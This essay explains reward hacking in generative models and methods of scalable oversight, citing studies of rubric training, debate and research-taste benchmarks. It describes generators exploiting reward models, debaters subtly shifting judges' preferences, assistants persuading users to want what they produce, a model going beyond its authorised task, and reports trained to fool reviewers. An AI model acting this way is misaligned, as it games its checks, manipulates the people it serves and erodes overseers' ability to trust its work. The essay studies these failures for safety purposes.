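
If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them out. In the best-of-N example, half the winning score was error. Averaging nine such scores with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 1/9, and the proportion of the winning score due to error from 50% to 10%. But if half of each model's error variance comes from a bias common to all nine, the variance falls only to 0.56 and the proportion to 36%. Adding more models with the same bias could never bring that proportion below a third.

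Yuan and colleagues averaged the reward models' ranks instead of their scores, so that one model's extreme score couldn't decide the result. With the same training settings, the average of nine reward models came second in GPT-4's ratings in three of four tests and never came first. PickScore did best with the generator BrushNet, and HPSv2 did best with FLUX.1 Fill. Averaging is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't yet know which reward model suits the generator.

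Combining scores doesn't prevent reward hacking. Hong and colleagues still got over-saturated pictures when they combined HPSv2 with the object detector, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that their own average remained vulnerable. A calibrated version, which accounts for how far apart two pictures rank, did worse on several reward models but better with GPT-4, whose rating for FLUX.1 Fill rose from 87.6 to 88.5. The calibrated version also amplified the biases that the reward models shared, so the researchers gave more weight to two models that mainly measure how well a picture matches the text.

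Developers can also target known weaknesses. Ban and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their reward model's training images so that the model would depend less on those properties. They also subtracted points for unrequested additions and for the kinds of reward hacking they had observed, though such penalties cannot cover kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

### Stories trained against a rubric

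A model can learn to exploit a written rubric, as it can a single score for taste, even though each criterion describes something that readers value. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write short stories, using a fixed rubric and a model judge that scored each story separately. The training score climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate over the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off at roughly 55–65%. The trained model also repeated phrases more often than before and put nonsense characters in the middle of some sentences.

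Their remedy changes both how the judge scores stories and which criteria count.

1. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares all 28 pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. The average is always one half, so the scores cannot all drift upwards together.
3. Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. After every 100 updates, the researchers add another, starting with plot and character and ending with originality, for a total of 13.
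4. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
5. Each update makes stories with above-average totals more likely.

Suppose character has just been added as the third criterion, after prompt and plot. A story beats six of the other seven stories on character, three on prompt and four on plot. Its reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 = 0.68.

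Models trained on one criterion each kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around 100 updates and then declined. The researchers therefore chose to add a new criterion after 100 updates, to change the target before quality fell further.

To see which part of the remedy mattered, they also tested each part separately.

| Training method | Win rate over the untrained model (GPT-5.2 as judge) |
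|---|---|
| Separate scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% |
| Separate scores, criteria added in turn | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria added in turn | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Introducing the criteria in turn added another 4.3 points on this test, but on another writing benchmark the pairwise version with a fixed rubric scored higher, at 82.0 against 80.9. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, so ordering them from basics to style, as the researchers did, was apparently unnecessary.

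Three human annotators also preferred the trained model, choosing its story 70.5% of the time. Each judged the same 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.548). By the end of training, following the prompt carried only 1/24 of the weight (about 4%), yet the annotators preferred the trained model for following instructions 65.0% of the time.

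However, the annotators compared the trained model only with the untrained one. They also hadn't written the prompts, so their verdicts concern quality rather than whether the output matched what the prompt's writer meant. The evidence that the full method beats a fixed rubric comes entirely from language models, which may share some of the frozen judge's preferences. These models' estimates of the improvement over the untrained model also varied. On one benchmark, the trained model's win rate was 69% according to GPT-5.2, 65% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored the stories separately against a rubric, the average score fell slightly after training, from 40.8 to 40.0.

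### Loss of variety

Letting a judge pick one of two stories helps only if the stories differ in quality. Motwani and colleagues show that the expected gain is the average difference in quality multiplied by the judge's accuracy above chance. If the stories differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.04. If training halves the difference, the gain halves too.

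Training on human preferences often makes a system's outputs more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to typicality bias, raters' systematic liking for familiar text. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn their liking for the conventional.

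A small reward for familiarity can make rare styles much rarer. In an idealised update, training multiplies each result's probability by the exponential of its reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the result's original probability, the new probability is proportional to the square of the original. The table applies this to a generator that makes eight drafts for each client.

| Style | Share of drafts before | Share after | Chance of at least one in eight drafts before | Chance after |
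|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 50% | 68% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| Flat graphic | 30% | 25% | 94% | 90% |
| Photograph | 15% | 6% | 73% | 40% |
| Linocut | 5% | 0.7% | 34% | 5% |

Clients who want a watercolour notice no change, and the average satisfaction score may rise. A client who would have loved a linocut now sees one in about 1 of every 19 sessions, instead of 1 in 3. She can ask for a linocut if she knows the word. Otherwise, she depends on the generator to show her one, and so do methods that learn from choices between examples.

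Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a language model for several answers with their probabilities, then sampling from that list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than just asking for many answers. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the possible answers when asked for up to 100, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. A service could therefore start by asking for a varied set of drafts. Loss of variety also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct the variety in either direction.

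### Warning signs and human checks

| Warning sign during training | What may be happening | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while more results fail yes-or-no checks against the request | The generator is trading requested content for looks | Clients list what is missing from results for their own briefs |
| The training score rises while other scores stall or fall | The generator is exploiting one reward model | Clients compare the results with those of an earlier version, without knowing which is which |
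| The highest-scoring results share a glow, a pose or a phrase | The score overvalues that feature | A designer or editor inspects the top results |
| Results for the same brief become more alike | The generator is losing variety | Clients with unusual briefs look for anything close to what they meant among eight drafts |

For text, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking entropy, the share of word sequences that are unique, and the spread of the reward scores. If all three fall together, the model is probably losing variety. In the story experiment, entropy fell to 73% of its initial value with the fixed rubric and to 93% with Motwani and colleagues' method. But entropy only measures how unpredictable the words are, and a model can vary its wording while telling the same story each time. People therefore still have to read several stories written for the same prompt.

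Checking the generator with a second reward model is not enough if both reward models share a bias. When Yuan and colleagues trained longer on HPSv2, the other reward models' scores kept improving while GPT-4's ratings dropped markedly. Human verdicts should therefore decide whether training continues. *Z-Reward* (2026) sets a good example by having people compare images blind on the same held-out prompts used to track the reward. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes asking separately which image matches the text and which looks better, which is useful for catching a generator that improves on one while getting worse on the other. Its only judges were the paper's own authors, though, and a service should ask the people who wrote the briefs.

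The comparison should include earlier versions of the trained generator as well as the original. Suppose clients prefer the version after 500 updates to the original 75% of the time, and the version after 1,500 updates to the original 65% of the time. Both look like improvements on the original, but by the Bradley–Terry formula the later version would win only about 38% of comparisons with the earlier one. The service should go back to the version after 500 updates.

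Stopping there limits the damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that early stopping leaves the cause of reward hacking in place. Before training further, the service should collect clients' choices between the generator's current posters and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that repeating this cycle would raise the final quality, because the reward model would then score posters more like those it was trained on.

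## Overseeing work whose quality cannot be verified

The poster service can correct its training with fresh verdicts because a client can take in a whole poster and knows what she wanted it to do. Larger commissions are harder to judge. Suppose a novelist has an AI system draft a 400-page family saga from her notes, or a regional hiking federation orders a brand system with a logo, colours, typefaces, written rules and 400 templates for its clubs. Neither client is likely to inspect everything.

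Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the aim as evaluating and steering a more capable system with far fewer resources than it would take to do the work.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could write down how they do it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, because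 people then tend to make the same mistakes, and collecting more judgements doesn't cancel them out.

| Task | Example from research | Example from creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a mathematical result | Making a logo that one colour of thread can reproduce |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Identifying a bus in a picture | Making a logo that the secretary recognises as what she meant |
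| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Concluding from indirect tests that an AI system is safe | Designing a brand that will still serve 60 clubs in five years |

The secretary's logo is easy to supervise for a different reason from the bus. The bus is there whether or not anyone recognises it, but whether the logo is right depends partly on what she wants. On a small piece of work, her verdict therefore has an authority that no expert's has.

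That authority is weaker when the work is too long to check in full. Suppose 8 of the federation's 400 templates are faulty and an official opens 20 at random. She has about a 66% chance of missing all 8, and her approval covers only the 20 she saw. Delay also weakens it, because a novelist can say that the ending is the one she meant but can't yet know whether readers will feel cheated by it. The system may also have shaped her wishes. If it has proposed a second narrator every week for six months, she may sincerely want one by the end, and her approval then partly measures the system's influence on her.

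### Splitting the work into parts

One oversight method breaks a large judgement into smaller ones. For the novel, separate checkers could track each character's age, location and knowledge from chapter to chapter. For the brand system, they could test every template for contrast, logo size and licensed fonts.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. In its model, a person chooses what to check, rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose the claim is that every template follows the federation's rules. If a tenth of the templates break a rule, 29 random checks reduce the chance of wrongly accepting the claim to just under 5% (0.9²⁹). Random checks are poor at finding rare faults, however. If only one of 400 templates is faulty, reaching 5% takes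 about 1,200 random checks, three times the work of opening every template once.

Extra checks also give sound work more chances to fail. If the official wrongly fails a good template 1% of the time, a flawless brand system passes all 29 checks only 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' model applies only to statements that are definitely true or false. "The ending is moving" is not such a statement, and splitting it into smaller claims doesn't help, because a slow chapter that looks weak on its own may be what makes the next one work. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting a judgment requires a rule for combining the verdicts on its parts, which the federation can write for its templates but nobody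 has for a novel.

### Critiques from other models

An AI critic can tell the novelist that the narrator's sister is 12 in chapter 3 and 19 in chapter 9, although only two years have passed. The novelist can confirm the error by checking the two pages. Earlier research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. However, in a fact-checking study they also cite, a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

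When a critic calls a novel's ending sentimental, the novelist can't check the claim against the text. She may agree because the critic has put her own doubt into words, or because she can no longer read the ending any other way. It therefore makes sense for her to write down her own verdict before reading critiques of this kind. She can read critiques about ages and dates at any time, because she can check them against the manuscript.

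Adding critics may help less than expected, because critics can share blind spots just as reward models share biases. If five critics each overlook a serious fault 20% of the time, all five miss it in one case in 3,125 when their mistakes are independent, but in one case in five when they are copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues regard such correlation as a central unsolved problem for scalable oversight. A safety assessment that combines hundreds of AI-written results may be badly overconfident because the results share assumptions, even if each result is sound within its stated uncertainty.

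### Debate

In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Ideally, each exchange narrows the disagreement until the judge can settle what remains. If the dispute is over whether the federation's pale green disappears on cheap printers, the official can settle it with a test print.

The opponent matters because a lone advocate can leave things out. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments in which a single model argued for an answer and took questions from a judge. When the assigned answer was wrong half the time, judges were less accurate than with two debaters. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the model had obscured the relevant evidence.

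If models debate which of two endings is closer to what the novelist meant, only she can settle the question, because no physical test, such as a test print, can answer it. The debate may help her notice what she cares about, but it may also persuade her to accept an ending she didn't mean.

Holland and colleagues show that debate can carry this kind of influence even when it reaches the right verdict. In their mathematical model, one debater makes a long series of probability estimates and the other can challenge any that seem inaccurate. The judge must allow a small margin of error, so the first debater can bias each estimate slightly in a chosen direction without losing. Over many rounds, these biases add up and reveal information about a question the judge never had to decide, much as a thousand tosses would show that a coin lands heads 55% of the time when ten would not.

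A model has the same freedom in choosing which true points to make, how to frame them and when to make them. Suppose two models debate whether the federation's lettering is legible from across a street, and one illustrates every accurate point about lettering with a poster of a snowy peak. The official would correctly conclude that the lettering is legible, but might also start to prefer posters with peaks.

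Holland and colleagues measured the information in the debate's transcript but tested no human judges, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Their partial remedy is for the cross-examiner to look for a persistent lean over several rounds, which gives the judge more work. In a creative project, the evaluator can also compare the before-and-after lists of wishes. If the official's wishes have changed on something the debate wasn't about, the evaluator should ask her why.

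### Training on cases people can judge

Developers can also train a system on tasks that people judge well and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Clients can read a 2,000-word story in ten minutes, so a developer might train a model on verdicts about short stories and then have it write novels. But training on short stories never rewards the model for planting a clue in chapter 2 that matters in chapter 30. Clients' approval of the short stories doesn't show that the skill carries over to novels, which has to be tested. Fein and colleagues' reward model agreed with readers much less often on AI-written stories than on Reddit stories, and that is a smaller jump than from short stories to novels.

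Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers have to predict how well training will carry over to hard-to-supervise tasks, because they can't measure the result directly. Publishers are better placed because they can pay twenty people to read the whole novel.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about distant consequences. The researchers collected records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research, and found 502 points where the agent had two options and later events showed which was better. They gave other models the record up to each point and asked them to choose. A model scored only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

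The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% when only a completed check or more substantial later work could reveal the better choice. Giving two models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Pan and colleagues did improve a model's choices on unseen tasks by training it on the reasoning of a teacher that knew how each case turned out. The method needs recorded outcomes, which a brand system won't have for years. The federation could count how many clubs still use each template after two years, but it could not know that number today, however good its taste.

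### How well models judge research proposals

Researchers have no answer key either when they decide which project to pursue. In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences. TASTE here stands for "The AI Safety Taste Evaluation" and is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' graphic design study of the same name.

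Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

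| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not make the researchers agree more. Agreement rose only for judgements they still held with strong confidence afterwards, a result based on 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only these strong judgements, required the scores to differ by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. Their more conventional estimate is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both estimates apply to clear cases. On the full set of proposals, experts agreed about as often as would be expected by chance.

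The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Each model's margin of error is about ±10 points, so with 19 models tested, luck alone could put the best one close to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real skill.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. The instructions told researchers not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions but still gave it too much weight. When the question was hidden, their accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Overweighting a proposal's fit to its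 question is much the same mistake as judging a poster by its fit to the request when the client wanted something the request left out.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score, about 41%, may be noise because there were so few pairs, but a model can also score below chance by consistently favoring qualities that experts don't value.

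The experts' labels have weaknesses too. When Baig and colleagues presented the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the experts were given too few resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each.

### Why experts disagree about research

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 20% came from confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. More careful reading or better information could settle most of these, just as a fuller brief can settle disagreements for designers.

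In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Only this last kind of disagreement looks much like a difference in taste. Researchers who disagree about how well a technique will work can't both be right, although it may take an experiment to settle the question.

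The human review in Pan and colleagues' study shows that knowing the outcome can largely settle which choice was better. Two people reviewed 100 of the choices alongside their outcomes. When they judged one option clearly better, they agreed with the benchmark's label 98.8% of the time. The researchers had already removed cases with unclear outcomes, so agreement was bound to be high. Even so, no later event would bring two designers with different tastes to that level of agreement about a login screen.

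Other tests of research taste use a substitute for the truth, and each has a counterpart in creative work. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which papers gather citations, a form of popularity, though its creators suspect that this measure is flawed. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tests predictions of seven researchers' own preferences, learned from 15 comparisons by each. A model that imitated one of them perfectly would also imitate that person's mistakes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes models' tendencies when choosing a project's next step. It finds that they often lean towards scaling up or generalising the current result, which could be a good habit or a bad one.

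*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Experts who reviewed both without knowing their origin found that the AI proposals lagged behind the papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so good presentation can hide a weak plan.

### What carries over from creative work

Recording intent first is one of several habits from creative evaluation that are useful in research. A researcher's standards can slip when an agent returns an attractive write-up, much as a client's wishes can change when she sees a draft. Before the agent starts, the researcher can write down what the experiment is for and which result would count against the hypothesis.

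Evaluators should also measure how much judges agree before measuring accuracy. For their taste benchmark, Wu and colleagues accept labels only from panels of at least three experts who reach 60% agreement. In research, low agreement should also prompt evaluators to look for the missing fact, whereas clients with different tastes can be left to disagree.

Keeping checkable and contested parts separate matters even more in research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used. This is strong evidence that the agents are good at improving measurable behaviour. Any report should include a separate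 judgement of whether the benchmarks capture what would matter in a far more capable system.

In research as in design, agents should ask before acting, particularly when a wrong guess could have serious consequences. People can often check whether agents stayed within their instructions even when they can't check the quality of the work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed the scope of a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

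### Approval and truth

Unlike the secretary's approval, which is part of what makes her logo a success, a reviewer's approval doesn't make a research finding true. Suppose 80 of 100 research reports are right and 20 are wrong, and reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They approve 76 right reports and 6 wrong ones, so an approved report has a 7% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that training against the reviewers' verdicts makes wrong reports as convincing as right ones. Reviewers then approve 95% of both, and an approved report has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as before anyone read it, so approval is no longer evidence that a report is right.

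This is reward hacking with a human reviewer in place of the reward model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar impression in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval would leave errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. An agent might save a test for hidden scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

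Later work has corrected many bad judgements in science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research on making advanced AI safe can rely on this process, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

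*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It proposes that AI first do a great deal of empirical safety research, with the results then used to help automate conceptual research safely, though it grants that this could plausibly fail. The two sides differ mainly over how far people can trust the empirical stage. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even an ordinary safety test involves judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. The plan has a sound base if people can check those calls well enough, but otherwise errors in the empirical research may carry into everything that follows.

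### Creative work as a testbed

Creative tasks are well suited to testing oversight methods because mistakes do little harm and the person with the final say on what was meant is available to consult. A developer could give overseers a summary of a novel, 20 of its pages and the help of AI critics or debaters, then compare their verdicts with those of people who have read the whole book. The developer could also plant 20 errors of age, date or place and count how many each method finds and how many false alarms it raises. Planting errors provides an answer key without making the novel less realistic.

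Creative work is also a good setting for testing the influence that Holland and colleagues describe. The developer could randomly assign clients to two groups and hold debates on the same factual question for both, with one debater secretly told to promote watercolours to the first group and photographs to the second. If both groups reach the right answer but their wish lists move in opposite directions, the debates have swayed them on something they weren't asked to decide.

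The case against using creative tasks to test oversight is that success in them is usually measured by approval. Suppose an AI assistant makes novelists 20% happier with their drafts by persuading them to want what it writes well. In creative work this may count as a success, and some novelists would be glad of it. The same skill in a research assistant would make false findings more convincing. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because overseers who disagree with the novelist may have missed something or may have different tastes.

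Creative work is most useful as a testbed for checking whether a method finds known errors and for measuring how much an assistant's help changes people's minds. Higher satisfaction among novelists does not show that an assistant can be trusted with safety research. A method that finds errors planted in novels still needs the same test on research reports, because spotting a flawed experiment usually takes specialist knowledge and spotting a character's wrong age does not.
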